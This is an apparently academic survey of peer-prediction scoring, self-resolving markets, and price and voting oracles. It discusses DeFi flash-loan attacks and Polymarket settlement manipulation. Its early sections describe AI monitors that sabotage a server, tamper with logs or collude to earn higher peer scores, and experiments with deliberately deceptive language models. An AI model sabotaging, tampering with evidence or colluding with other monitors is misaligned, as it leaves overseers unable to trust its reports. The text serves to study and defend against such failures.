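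Tian proves that for any AI agent that receives a peer score on top of its other rewards, multiplying the peer score by at least a critical scale deters every false report. The critical scale is the largest ratio, across all possible lies, of what the agent would gain by lying to what it would lose in peer score. The gain includes what the agent could get from its best action after the lie. For the monitors, the critical scale is the factor of 85.

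The critical scale is finite if there are finitely many possible reports, the gains from lying are bounded, and each report implies a different forecast of what the others will say. It is infinite if the agent can shade its report by any amount and gains in proportion. Suppose the monitors report the share of customers who could reach the service. A lie of size h earns a monitor 0.1h and shifts the implied forecast of its peer's report by h/2. Under a quadratic score multiplied by w, the lie lowers the monitor's expected score by w(h/2)², so the monitor does best to exaggerate by 0.2/w. This is 0.02 if w is 10 and 0.002 if w is 100, and it never reaches zero. As under ordinary scoring rules, small lies still benefit the monitor because the gain is proportional to h and the loss to h².

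Tian also assumes that the agents report simultaneously, that an agent's score doesn't depend on its own actions, and that scoring reveals nothing that changes how the principal treats the agents later. This kind of peer score affects only what agents say, so the company still needs another way to make them work carefully.

### What agreement can't reveal

A peer score measures how reports fit together. It can't detect anything that changes all of them in the same way.

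If a monitor crashes the server, the other monitors honestly report what they see, and the peer scores are the same as in any other outage. Some scoring rules even reward the sabotage. In the Bayesian truth serum example, honest answers earn 0.047 on average, but "down" earns 0.53 when the service is down, because the other monitors didn't expect so many "down" reports. A monitor that secretly crashes the server and reports "down" earns about eleven times as much for its answer as it would on average without the sabotage.

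Record tampering has a similar effect. If the repair agent deletes a crash from a log that every monitor reads, the monitors will all honestly report "up". Adding monitors helps only if some of them get their evidence elsewhere.

Copies of one AI model can agree because they share errors, even when nobody has tampered with anything. Suppose each of two copies is right 70% of the time, as before, but they always make the same mistakes. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, their average score is 0.471, compared with 0.051 for equally accurate monitors whose errors are independent. A company that chose its monitors by their peer scores would end up with models that share errors. Using models from different developers reduces the problem only to the extent that their errors differ.

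### Collusion and side payments

Multiplying the payments by 85 deters a monitor from lying alone, but it also raises the reward for lying together. Honest monitors now earn about 65 a night each, while monitors that both always say "up" earn about 75 each, plus whatever they gain from their stake. Payments meant to offset a stake of 1 therefore give each monitor about 10 more a night for colluding than for being honest.

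The colluders don't need to recruit everyone. Under Miller and colleagues' rule, a monitor that sees "down" expects an honest peer to say "up" with probability 0.553, and it earns more by lying if the probability that its peer says "up" is above 0.607. If the company picks the peer at random from a large pool, the probability passes that threshold when slightly more than 12% of the pool always says "up". Any monitor that knows this then has a reason to say "up" too, even if it has no stake and has never spoken to the colluders.

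Side payments make collusion even harder to prevent, because reporters who share their earnings care only about the total. The company can't observe the truth, so the total depends only on the reports. A coalition of all the reporters can therefore submit whichever combination of reports pays most every night, whatever its members have seen. The company could make every combination pay the same total, but then lying would cost the coalition nothing, and even the smallest stake would be reason enough to lie. So no peer payment can deter a coalition of all the reporters. Anyone with a large enough stake could organise one, just as someone might bribe the voters who settle a bet.

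Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings looked for payments that resist more limited collusion. Their 2009 mechanism penalises or eliminates equilibria in which everyone uses the same uninformative strategy, according to Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*. The mechanism requires the principal to know how likely each observation is.

That knowledge helps because unanimity can be a sign of collusion. Ten honest, independent monitors would all say "up" on only about 2% of nights. If the company pays nothing on unanimous nights, honest monitors therefore lose little, while colluding monitors that always say "up" earn nothing. Colluders who can plan in more detail could have a few members dissent each night. An earlier scheme by Jurca and Faltings (2005) instead compared some reports with a trusted one, which colluders can't control.

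### A few checks against the truth

Gao and colleagues argue that a principal with access to trusted reports may do better to drop peer scores. Their main example is students who grade each other's essays. Reading an essay takes effort, but its length and formatting are visible at a glance. If all the students grade by length, they can agree with each other without reading the essays.

They prove that every peer mechanism that works without knowing the probabilities has this weakness in some settings. Such a mechanism uses only the reports, so it can't distinguish between signals that produce the same pattern of reports. If one of those signals takes less effort to observe, every reporter prefers it because the reward is the same.

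The alternative is to check a random fraction p of the reports against trusted reports, reward agreement, and pay a flat amount for the rest. If careful work takes effort worth c to a reporter and raises the expected reward for a checked report by d, the reporter does best to work carefully whenever pd is greater than c, whatever the other reporters do.

Suppose looking at the service costs a monitor 0.01 and an engineer can always establish what happened. The company scores each checked report with Dasgupta and Ghosh's formula, using the engineer's finding in place of the peer's report. An honest monitor then averages 0.128 per check, while one that reports "up" on even dates and "down" on odd ones averages zero. Checking about 8% of reports is enough for the expected payment to cover the cost of looking.

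Suppose the company also gives peer scores for the unchecked reports. Monitors that all report by date earn 0.5 for each of these reports, compared with 0.051 for honest monitors. The company then has to check about 80% of reports before honest reporting earns more than reporting by date. That is about ten times as many as it would need to check without peer scores, because the checks must now outweigh the reward for agreeing with the group.

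Gao and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, none of the peer mechanisms of this kind they knew of reduces the number of checks needed. They add that flat payments combined with checks worked well over three years in a large class. Checks also help when a monitor has a stake in its report. A monitor that falsely reports "up" loses 0.337 per check on average, so a company that checks one report in ten can offset a stake of 1 by multiplying the check reward by about 30. Colluding with other monitors doesn't reduce that loss.

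The argument counts only the number of checks and treats the rewards as free, which suits grades and training rewards better than money. It also compares checks alone with a mechanism that treats all reporters alike. In 2015, Luca de Alfaro and colleagues proposed arranging students in layers, where trusted reports check the top layer and peer prediction gives each layer below a reason to be honest. If the top layer has a strong enough incentive, honesty is the only equilibrium, so a few checks can support many reporters, but the students have to know which layer they are in. Gao and colleagues themselves suggest that a principal might need fewer checks if it chose which reports to check based on their contents.

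None of this helps when nobody can ever establish the truth. Researchers have tested peer scores on language models for use in such cases.

### Training and testing language models with peer scores

In the method of Qiu and colleagues, several models, called participants, answer the same question. A separate model, the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after reading another participant's answer. The participant whose answer the expert read scores the logarithm of the ratio of the second probability to the first. If its answer raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.06, it scores ln 3, or about 1.1. The expert does not have to judge whether an answer is correct.

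In the training experiment, the researchers used four copies of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and told one copy to deceive. The questions came from a set of 37,079 in 85 subjects. The expert had only 135 million parameters. The researchers fine-tuned an 8B model on 50,000 deceptive answers, then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer score. This recovered most of the accuracy the model had lost. Using a judge model's grades instead worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

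Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the scores could tell honest and deceptive versions of the same model apart. Judge models did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size, while peer scores still told the versions apart when it was more than 100 times the size of the expert. They suggest that a weak expert relies more on the answer it reads because it can't work out the answer itself, so a misleading answer harms its forecast more. They saw similar trends with participants from different model families, and with a model that had learned, through ordinary training on human feedback, to mislead people.

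The advantage of small experts doesn't hold in every pairing. With Qwen2.5-7B as the participant, the honest version outscored the deceptive one on 80% of questions when the expert had 0.5 billion parameters, but on only 44% when it had 3 billion. The next table shows the correlation between each method's scores and whether answers were correct, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. A correlation of 1 is perfect, and 0 means no relationship.

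| Parameters of the expert or judge | Correlation for peer scores | Correlation for a judge's grades |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 billion | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues point out that such correlations tend to be low when one of the two measures only records whether an answer is right or wrong. But the negative value for the largest expert means that wrong answers tended to score higher than correct ones. The correlation between average score and average accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The researchers recommend choosing the expert by testing candidates on questions with known answers, so even this method benefits from access to some correct answers.

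Their theorems cover a participant that deceives alone. To study collusion, they varied how many of four participants were deceptive. With a 7B expert, honest participants scored higher when only one participant was deceptive, but deceptive ones scored higher when there were two or three. With a 0.36B expert, honesty generally kept its advantage, though results were mixed when three were deceptive. Even then, a participant that switched from honesty to deception alone generally lowered its own score. The deceptive models were told to lie convincingly but hadn't agreed on a particular lie, so models that coordinate could be harder to catch.

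*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses peer scores to improve answers without retraining the models. One model proposes answers, and three different models of about 7 billion parameters each judge whether they are correct. Yuqing Kong's determinant mechanism rewards the judges for informative agreement over batches of eight questions. Each judge's probabilities shift towards the reports that earn more, and after ten rounds the judges' majority vote decides the verdict.

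On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, this raised the majority vote's accuracy to 70.7%, compared with 60.0% for the best of four other methods. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, accuracy rose from 78.0% to 87.0%. On the much harder GPQA, it rose from 18.1% to 22.5%, still below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. The weakest judge on MMLU improved from 42% to 69%, and all three judges ended within one percentage point of each other.

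These gains show that the judges can learn from one another, but nothing in the tests gave a judge a reason to lie. The convergence proof also covers only judges that stay close to a truthful starting point, so it doesn't show that colluding judges would become honest. Chen and colleagues assume that the judges' errors are independent given the truth, because the models run separately. Running separately prevents the models from copying each other's answers, but models trained on similar text can still make the same mistakes.

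Human reporters who copy from the same language model can share its mistakes too. Their reports agree with each other, so an ordinary peer score rewards them. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) builds on peer prediction to address this problem. It cites a study in which as many as 40% of workers on Mechanical Turk used language models to cheat at summarising text.

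A principal that has the model's answers can correct for this by comparing workers only on questions where the model gave the same answer. Workers who copy the model all give that answer, so their agreement carries no information. Workers who did the task still agree more often than they would by chance, as long as they noticed something that the model missed. But the principal has to guess which model the workers used.

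### Markets that settle on their own forecasts

Prediction markets normally need someone to establish the outcome before they can pay. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, replace the outcome with the market's last forecast. Traders arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and report a new one. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed probability. A trader who moved the forecast from s to q then receives

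r ln(q/s) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − s)),

where r is the final forecast. The last few traders get a flat fee instead.

The flat fee is there because a trader could mislead someone who arrives soon afterwards. Suppose the forecast is 0.5, and the first trader's private information lowers it to 0.49 but could have raised it to 0.99. If only one poorly informed trader follows, the first earns the most by claiming 0.99. The second believes the claim and repeats it, so the first earns about 0.64 instead of almost nothing. If many traders with independent information trade in between, their evidence outweighs the false claim, and the final forecast becomes a reasonable stand-in for the truth. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is then an equilibrium. Everyone repeating the same forecast is also an equilibrium, but it pays nothing.

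The proof assumes that traders start from the same beliefs, trade only once and earn money only from the market. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026), which considers such markets as part of a larger design, raises concerns about the assumption that traders don't care about the outcome and the power of the last trader, whose forecast determines everyone else's pay. Because the last trader gets a flat fee, lying doesn't reduce that trader's pay. The random ending limits this danger. If a market closes with probability 0.04 after each report and pays the last five traders a flat fee, a trader has an 18% chance of getting the fee but only a 4% chance of being last. However, a trader who can return under other names could take a position early and then keep pushing the forecast towards it.

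Srinivasan and colleagues leave experiments to future work. Researchers ran a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, and settled it on the final prices because the replications took too long. The market predicted 75% of the replication outcomes correctly, but according to the review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), it was not a test of paying traders this way, because they had believed that the real outcomes would determine their pay.

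*Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes settling a market on evidence that traders submit and others can inspect, instead of on the traders' beliefs. A trader can submit evidence, take a position, or do both. Settling on evidence makes it harder for a trader with a stake to settle the question by assertion, but it also gives that trader a reason to fabricate evidence. The paper considers using peer prediction to verify the evidence when nobody knows the truth, but colluding traders could then vouch for each other's fabrications.

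## Price oracles in decentralized finance

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in identical copies. It can store programs as well as payments, and these programs can hold money and pay it out under fixed rules. Every computer runs the same program and has to get the same result, so the program can use only data that is already on the ledger. It can't look up a price on an exchange. An oracle puts prices and other outside data on the ledger. Some oracles use the result of a vote, but price oracles usually copy or combine market prices.

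Decentralized finance consists of financial services that run on such programs. Lenders don't know who the borrowers are and can't sue them, so each borrower first deposits collateral, usually another digital token. The lending program multiplies the number of tokens by the oracle's price and lends a fraction of the result, say 75%. A borrower with collateral worth 2,000 dollars can borrow 1,500. If the borrower never repays, the lenders keep the collateral, and they lose nothing as long as it sells for at least 1,500 dollars. A borrower who can raise the oracle's price enough can therefore borrow more than the collateral is worth and profit by not repaying.

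### Quadrupling a price

Many tokens trade in automated pools. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 tokens and 1,000 dollars, and trades with anyone as long as the number of tokens times the number of dollars stays at 1,000,000. Its quoted price is the number of dollars divided by the number of tokens, which is 1 dollar per token.

A trader now spends 1,000 dollars in the pool. The pool then holds 2,000 dollars and must keep only 500 tokens for the product to stay constant, so the trader gets the other 500. The quoted price rises to 2,000/500 = 4. A lending program that reads this price counts the trader's 500 tokens as 2,000 dollars of collateral and lends 1,500. The trader never repays and ends up 500 dollars ahead.

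If the token still trades at 1 dollar elsewhere, traders will buy it there and sell it to the pool until the pool's price returns to 1 dollar. They buy 500 tokens for 500 dollars and sell them for 1,000, so they make 500 dollars too. The lenders have given up 1,500 dollars for tokens worth 500, so they lose 1,000.

Larger attacks are more profitable. A trader who spends s dollars gets collateral that the lending program values at s(1 + s/1000) dollars. If the program lends 75% of that value, the trader profits once s is above about 333. Spending 2,000 dollars brings a profit of 2,500 dollars if the program has enough to lend.

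This is event manipulation. The pool's price really is 4, and the trader has not misreported anything or broken into the oracle. But that price applies only to the next tiny trade. Selling all 500 tokens back to the pool would bring in 1,000 dollars, not 2,000, and once the price has returned to 1, the tokens are worth at most 500 dollars. The lenders need to know what the collateral would sell for after a default, and they can't learn that from the latest price, even when it is reported accurately. Protecting the oracle against hackers wouldn't help, because the attack works through ordinary trades.

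The trader can do this without any money of their own by using a *flash loan*, which is taken out and repaid within a single transaction. If the borrower can't repay, the blockchain cancels the whole transaction, so the lender risks almost nothing. Suppose the trader takes a flash loan of 1,500 dollars, spends 500 on 500 tokens elsewhere and uses the other 1,000 to push the pool's price to 4. The trader deposits the 500 tokens, borrows 1,500 dollars against them, and sells the tokens bought from the pool back to it for 1,000. After repaying the flash loan, the trader has 1,000 dollars left, ignoring fees.

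In February 2020, an attacker did much the same to the lending service bZx, using a flash loan to more than double the price of sUSD, a token meant to be worth one dollar. The attacker bought more sUSD elsewhere at the normal price and borrowed ether against it, for a profit of about 2,400 ether, then worth over $600,000. In October 2020, another attacker took about $24 million from Harvest Finance, which invested its users' deposits. Harvest valued its shares using a pool that exchanged one dollar-backed token for another. The attacker moved the pool's exchange rate to lower the share price, bought shares, then moved the rate back and cashed them in. The attacker repeated this many times, moving the price only slightly each time.

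### Mango Markets and the Eisenberg case

In October 2022, the trader Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million from Mango Markets, a trading and lending program. According to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, he traded with himself to inflate the value of the program's token, MNGO. He then borrowed other users' crypto against MNGO perpetuals, which are futures contracts with no end date. The scheme included pushing up MNGO's price on other exchanges.

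Blockworks' *Mango Markets crypto trader seeks acquittal or new trial* reports that at Eisenberg's trial in 2024, his lawyers called this a "successful, legal trading strategy" that Mango Markets had allowed. Prosecutors told the jury, "The more he pumped, the more he could steal", and the pool did let him borrow more as the price rose. The jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud.

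In May 2025, Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three convictions without finding the trades lawful. He vacated the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong place. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) describes the two links to New York that prosecutors had offered: a vendor with staff in Manhattan who had helped an exchange spot the manipulation, and an investor in Poughkeepsie who had tried and failed to withdraw MNGO. The judge ruled that neither was an essential part of the crimes. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) noted that the Justice Department was free to decide whether to prosecute the two commodities charges again.

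The judge acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud, partly because he found no false statement. Prosecutors had argued that pressing the "borrow" button implied that Eisenberg's collateral was valuable. The judge replied that Mango Markets measured the collateral's value itself, so Eisenberg had not misrepresented it. The judge also found no evidence that borrowing on the platform included a promise to repay, since it had no terms of service.

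The prosecutors appealed the acquittal. In a filing of December 22, 2025, they argued that the word "borrow" implies an intention to repay, and that the platform's user guide required borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral until they had repaid. They also compared the program to the software banks use to approve loans, and pointed out that people could change or pause it and had done so after the attack. Eisenberg received a four-year prison sentence for an unrelated offence.

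Supporters of "code is law" hold that users may do anything a blockchain program permits. The judge's ruling supports this view only in part. According to WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025), the court accepted that a platform's functions can affect what its users may expect of each other. But the court judged the alleged manipulation on other exchanges by its effect on the wider market, where Mango's code was irrelevant. Fraud law fits event manipulation poorly because it concerns false statements, whereas the law against market manipulation covers the trades themselves.

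### What the defences cost

A lending program can use the average price over a period instead of the latest one. If the attacker holds the pool's price at 4 for 12 seconds, a one-hour average rises only from 1 to 1.01. A flash loan can't move this average, because the attacker has to repay it before any time has passed. An attacker who wants to keep the price at 4 for the whole hour must keep buying the tokens that other traders sell to the pool.

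But an average also responds slowly to real changes. If the token crashes from 1 dollar to 0.5, the one-hour average is still 0.75 half an hour later. Anyone can then buy tokens at 0.5, borrow 0.5625 dollars against each one and keep the difference. A longer window makes manipulation more expensive but leaves this opportunity open for longer.

Another defence is to take the median, or middle value, of several sources. If three exchanges quote 1, 1 and 4, the median is 1, so an attacker has to move at least two of the prices. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) describes how the oracle network Chainlink does this. Several firms each compute an average price across many exchanges, weighted by trading volume. Independent operators each take the median of the firms' figures, and the network publishes the median of the operators' results.

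A median protects best when its sources move independently, but prices for the same asset move together. If someone pushes up the price on a large exchange, other traders buy on the cheaper exchanges and sell on the expensive one, which raises prices on the cheaper exchanges too. A small token may trade in only one or two places, which leaves too few prices for a useful median. The median also doesn't reflect a genuine price change until the change has reached enough of the sources.

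The program can also lend a smaller share of the collateral's value. At 50%, the trader who spends 1,000 dollars in the pool gets a loan of 1,000 and gains nothing. But if the trader spends 2,000, the profit is still 1,000, and honest borrowers have to put up more collateral for every loan.

A cap on the total amount the program lends against the token works better. With a cap of 300 dollars and loans of up to 75% of the collateral's value, an attacker who buys all the collateral from the pool must spend about 306 dollars to borrow 300. An attacker who buys 100 tokens elsewhere at 1 dollar each and moves the pool's price with a flash loan can still gain 200 dollars, but the lenders can't lose more than the cap. The cap also restricts honest owners of the token, who together can't borrow more than 300 dollars.

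### Betting on the next five minutes

Prediction markets that settle on a price have the same weakness. On Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain, people can bet on whether Bitcoin will end each five-minute window at or above its starting price. The right side pays $1 and the wrong side nothing. From the contract's launch on February 12, 2026 until that August, it settled on a single Chainlink price at the close. Someone who had bet on "up" could therefore buy Bitcoin on an exchange in the last few seconds to try to raise the price enough to win. Unlike the manipulators in Robin Hanson's laboratory experiment, such a trader could change what the contract paid.

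Dai and colleagues model this with two markets. In their numerical example, Bitcoin's true value is either 1 above or 1 below the line, with equal probability. One order to buy or sell Bitcoin arrives early and another just before the close. Each order has a 0.3 chance of coming from a trader who knows the true value, and otherwise comes from someone who buys or sells at random. A market maker, who quotes prices and trades with whoever arrives, sets the price to Bitcoin's expected value given the orders so far. An early buy therefore moves the price to 0.3 above the line, and an early sell moves it to 0.3 below. The contract settles on the final price plus random noise of up to 0.1 in either direction.

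The manipulator knows nothing about Bitcoin. She sometimes buys an "up" contract for 0.5 and is then the only person who can trade just before the close. If the early Bitcoin trade was a buy, her contract is already certain to win and she does nothing, but if it was a sell, the contract will lose unless she buys Bitcoin.

The Bitcoin market maker can't tell her order from an informed one, so the more often she takes part, the less any late purchase raises the price. The model's formulas imply that she does best by taking part only about 4% of the time. Her purchase then lifts the price from 0.3 below the line to 0.026 below it, which gives her contract a 37% chance of paying. She loses about 0.27 on the Bitcoin and gains 0.37 on the contract.

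An ordinary buyer of "up" also pays 0.5, but the contract now pays out only 47% of the time. Without manipulation, a genuine late purchase after an early sale would bring Bitcoin's price back to the line. Now Bitcoin's market maker suspects that the buyer is a manipulator and raises the price by less. The ordinary buyer of "up" therefore loses money on average, even without trading with a manipulator. Most of that loss goes to the prediction market's market maker, who sells a contract worth about 0.48 on average for 0.5. Bitcoin becomes cheaper to trade, but its closing price is a less accurate measure of its true value.

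A longer contract gives the manipulator fewer chances to change the result, because more orders arrive before the close and informed traders gradually move the price away from the line. One last purchase can change the result only if the earlier buys and sells nearly cancel out. In the example, this happens about 15% of the time with 10 earlier orders and 3.5% of the time with 30. The manipulator still buys contracts as often, but pushing the price is rarely worthwhile.

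### Evidence of manipulation

A small push to Bitcoin's price at the end of a five-minute window could be enough to change the outcome of a Polymarket bet, because the price typically moved by less than 0.07% over the window. That could justify moving Bitcoin even though the bets are small compared with Bitcoin trading. In the typical window, people traded about 105,000 one-dollar contracts on Polymarket and $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance, the largest crypto exchange.

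Dai and colleagues compared Binance trading before and after the launch. After it, net buying or selling in the last ten seconds of each window rose by 50% and price movements rose by 15%, relative to the rest of the window. About a tenth of the final price movement then reversed within the next ten seconds, whereas the effect of real news would have lasted. There was no such reversal before the launch.

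The pattern was much stronger when the bet was still close. In about 6% of windows, the market gave each side a 40% to 60% chance ten seconds before the end. Relative to earlier trading, the final burst of trading in these windows was about 3.9 times as large as in the others, and a quarter of the price movement reversed. As the model predicts, market makers on Binance also offered to trade more Bitcoin near the current price.

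The researchers then labelled a window as manipulated if its final burst was among the largest 10% relative to typical trading earlier in that window. These 1,613 windows were disproportionately at night and on weekends, when it takes less money to move the price. The table shows how often the less likely side won when the final burst favoured it, compared with how often it won in normal windows.

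| Market's probability for the favourite | Underdog wins after a push in its favour | Underdog wins in normal windows |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 65% | 41% |
| 60–70% | 68% | 29% |
| 70–80% | 54% | 18% |
| 80–90% | 54% | 9% |
| 90–100% | 34% | 1% |

These win rates alone don't prove manipulation, because late news that made people sell Bitcoin would also make favourites lose. The reversals and the larger bursts when a bet was close are harder to explain by such news.

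Hedging is another innocent explanation, but it fits the trades poorly. A market maker who has sold many "up" contracts might buy Bitcoin to offset the risk. When one side is almost certain to win, however, the contract's value barely changes with Bitcoin's price, so there is almost nothing to hedge. Yet a third of the pushes against such favourites succeeded. Market makers also built up their positions throughout the window, while the Bitcoin purchases came in a burst at the end.

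### Who gained and who lost

Polymarket's trades are public, so Dai and colleagues could calculate the profit of each account, or wallet. They classified a wallet as a manipulator if it traded in at least five manipulated windows and made a total of at least $2,000 in those windows.

| Group | Wallets | Profit in manipulated windows | Profit in normal windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulators | 821 | $8.2 million | $0.1 million |
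| Market makers | 227 | −$0.6 million | $3.1 million |
| Everyone else | 242,107 | −$7.6 million | −$3.2 million |

The totals cover one contract over eight weeks, before fees. Market makers largely avoided the manipulators by offering far fewer contracts when a bet was close and about to end. The market makers' overall profit fits the model, in which they gain on average, but they could also have earned it from ordinary trading.

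The manipulators' profits are weaker evidence than the trading patterns. The researchers picked the manipulators' wallets because they had made money in manipulated windows, so the group would show a profit in those windows even if some members were only lucky. Lucky traders would also tend to break even in other windows. The method doesn't match wallets to orders on Binance, so it can't show that a particular winner pushed the price. A stricter test would be to pick wallets by one month's profits and check whether they also won the next month.

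### Longer contracts and averaged prices

Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract settled by the same rule and was the most heavily traded of its kind before the five-minute contract launched. Dai and colleagues measured its effect in the months before that launch, allowing for the possibility that trading is unusual on the quarter hour anyway. Net trading on Binance rose by only 7% in the last ten seconds, with no detectable effect on price movements and no reversal. The contract was heavily traded, so a lack of money at stake can't explain the small effect. It fits the model, in which Bitcoin has usually moved too far from its opening price after fifteen minutes for a final push to matter.

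Averaging had a similar effect. Polymarket announced the change on July 30, 2026, two weeks after Bloomberg reported the study's first version. From August 14, the five-minute contract settled on average prices over 60 seconds, so a push in the last ten seconds counted for only a sixth as much. The final burst of trading fell from 30% to 13% above its pre-launch level and was no longer larger when the bet was close. When the market gave the favourite at least a 90% chance with a minute left, underdogs won 2.5% of the time after a push in their favour and 2.0% of the time in normal windows.

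The researchers also followed 921 wallets that had met their definition of a manipulator in the 79 days before the change. These wallets had made $7.4 million in manipulated windows, but made only $8,000 in the 79 days from August 14. Some of that fall would have happened anyway if wallets had made the list partly by luck. The disappearance of the extra trading in close bets is better evidence that averaging worked, because it doesn't depend on how the researchers chose the wallets. They found little sign that manipulators responded by spreading their purchases over the whole minute.

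## Oracles that settle bets by vote or by published source

A prediction market on whether a ceasefire has begun or a president wore a suit can't be settled from an exchange price, so someone has to decide the answer. Kalshi's own staff decide. Polymarket leaves contested questions to UMA, a separate service where holders of a digital token vote on what happened.

### From a proposal to a vote

Each Polymarket question has written rules that name a source for the answer and an end date. According to Polymarket's documentation, once the outcome is known, someone proposes an answer and posts a bond, typically $750. For the next two hours, anyone can dispute the answer by posting an equal bond. If nobody does, the market pays out on the proposed answer, and the proposer gets the bond back plus a reward. A proposer who is wrong or too early loses the bond, and part of it goes to the disputer.

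If the disputer's share is half, a successful dispute gains $375 and a failed one loses $750, so disputing pays only for someone who is more than two-thirds sure of winning. That isn't quite the same as being more than two-thirds sure that the proposal is false.

The first dispute leads to a new proposal. If someone disputes that too, a debate of a day or two follows, and then a vote. According to UMA's documentation, voters lock up, or stake, their tokens, and each vote counts in proportion to the tokens staked. They vote in secret for 24 hours and reveal their votes over the next 24. An answer wins once it has at least 65% of the staked tokens. Voters who chose another answer, or didn't vote, lose some of their tokens to the majority.

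Few proposed answers are disputed. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,604 disputes for 159,447 proposals, or about 1%. Many disputes are routine. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, found that more than half of those they studied arose because someone had proposed an answer before the time the rules specified. According to The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*, a newer version of UMA's oracle accepts proposals only from approved addresses, though anyone can still dispute them.

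### Paying voters to agree

The idea behind the vote goes back to *SchellingCoin* (2014), a proposal by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the blockchain Ethereum. It builds on the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that people who can't communicate often coordinate by choosing whatever stands out. Two prisoners who must pick the same number from a list will probably choose 100,000 if the others are numbers like 59,049 and 76,241. Buterin suggested asking many people for a fact, such as the dollar price of ether, and paying those whose answers fell in the middle half. Each person expects the others to give the true price because it stands out, and so gives it too. A later version for yes-or-no questions pays everyone who votes with the majority.

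This is the simplest form of peer prediction, and it has the same uninformative equilibria, since voters are rewarded for any answer they all give. Buterin recognised that someone with more than half the votes could choose the answer. Someone with 49% could announce a false answer in advance, and others might follow to avoid ending up in the minority. Buterin thought that a group with 1% would probably fail, even if it offered a small bribe, because it would be too hard to move voters away from the true answer.

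### A bribe that costs nothing

*The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a cleverer bribe that Andrew Miller devised. Suppose each voter earns 10 for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise. A briber promises 11 to everyone who votes for the false answer, payable only if the false answer loses. The briber makes the promise binding, for example by putting the money in a blockchain program that pays out automatically.

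| Your vote | You earn if the true answer wins | You earn if the false answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| True | 10 | 0 |
| False, without the promise | 0 | 10 |
| False, with the promise | 11 | 10 |

Once the briber makes this promise, a voter earns more by voting for the false answer, whichever answer wins. If everyone reasons this way, the false answer wins and the briber owes nothing. The briber needs only enough money to make the promise believable. With 100 equal voters, at most 49 can vote for the false answer and lose, so 539 is enough.

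The argument assumes that voters care only about these payments and that nobody makes a counteroffer. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, a later post on an Ethereum research forum, argues that even the plain scheme may be fairly resistant to bribery. One possible obstacle is a second briber, someone who would lose money if the false answer won and who promises 11 to everyone who votes for the true answer if it loses. Each voter then earns 11 in the minority and 10 in the majority, so the better vote depends on how the others vote. Whichever answer wins, one of the bribers has to pay anyone who voted for the other one.

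### Deposits, appeals and forks

A simple reply, which Buterin credits to Paul Sztorc, is to make voters put down a large deposit and to take a larger share of the minority's deposits when the vote is closer. If a voter on the losing side of a close vote forfeits 500, the briber has to promise more than 510 instead of 10. Paying 49 voters would then take about 25,000. The bribe still costs nothing if it works, but fewer people can believably promise that much.

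Another defense is to let the next round of voters decide who earned a reward in this one. A briber would then have to corrupt later rounds as well. But if voters expect a briber to win some distant round by paying the full cost, they have a reason to vote the briber's way in every earlier round. Buterin also considers having voters agree to split their votes, so that the truth wins narrowly and the briber has to pay everyone who voted against it. This fails because each voter would earn more by joining the bribed side.

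In *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* (2015), Buterin proposes letting anyone appeal the result of a vote by depositing 50 times the normal reward. The system then splits into two copies, called forks, one that accepts the original answer and one that rejects it. Each fork has its own token. Users decide which fork to keep using, and the tokens on the abandoned fork lose their value.

If the normal reward is 10, a voter who raises the alarm against a false majority gains 550 when users choose the truthful fork. A voter who opposes a true majority and raises a false alarm loses 600. So if users choose well, someone gains by exposing any false result, and voting for the truth is the only equilibrium. The voting program can't distinguish an honest vote from a bribed one, even when the result is impossible, such as a temperature of four billion degrees in San Francisco. The appeal works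 because people outside the vote can see what happened.

A fork can duplicate the voting tokens but not the dollars that back a bet. Buterin notes that a system that relies on forking must not directly control anything of value that a fork can't copy. Someone would still have to decide which fork determines who receives Polymarket's dollars.

### What it costs to buy a verdict

UMA's main defence is that corrupting a vote should cost an attacker more than they can gain from it. Voters have to wait a week to withdraw staked tokens, and UMA expects the token's price to fall sharply in that week if the voters have approved something plainly false.

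Liu and colleagues use this principle to calculate a minimum stake. If a false verdict could gain its backers $1 million and controlling the vote takes 65% of the stake, voters must have at least $1.54 million at risk, because 65% of that is $1 million. They applied this test to 3,029 disputed Polymarket markets, using the total value of open bets as the possible gain. In 24 of them, the combined stake of all UMA's voters was too small.

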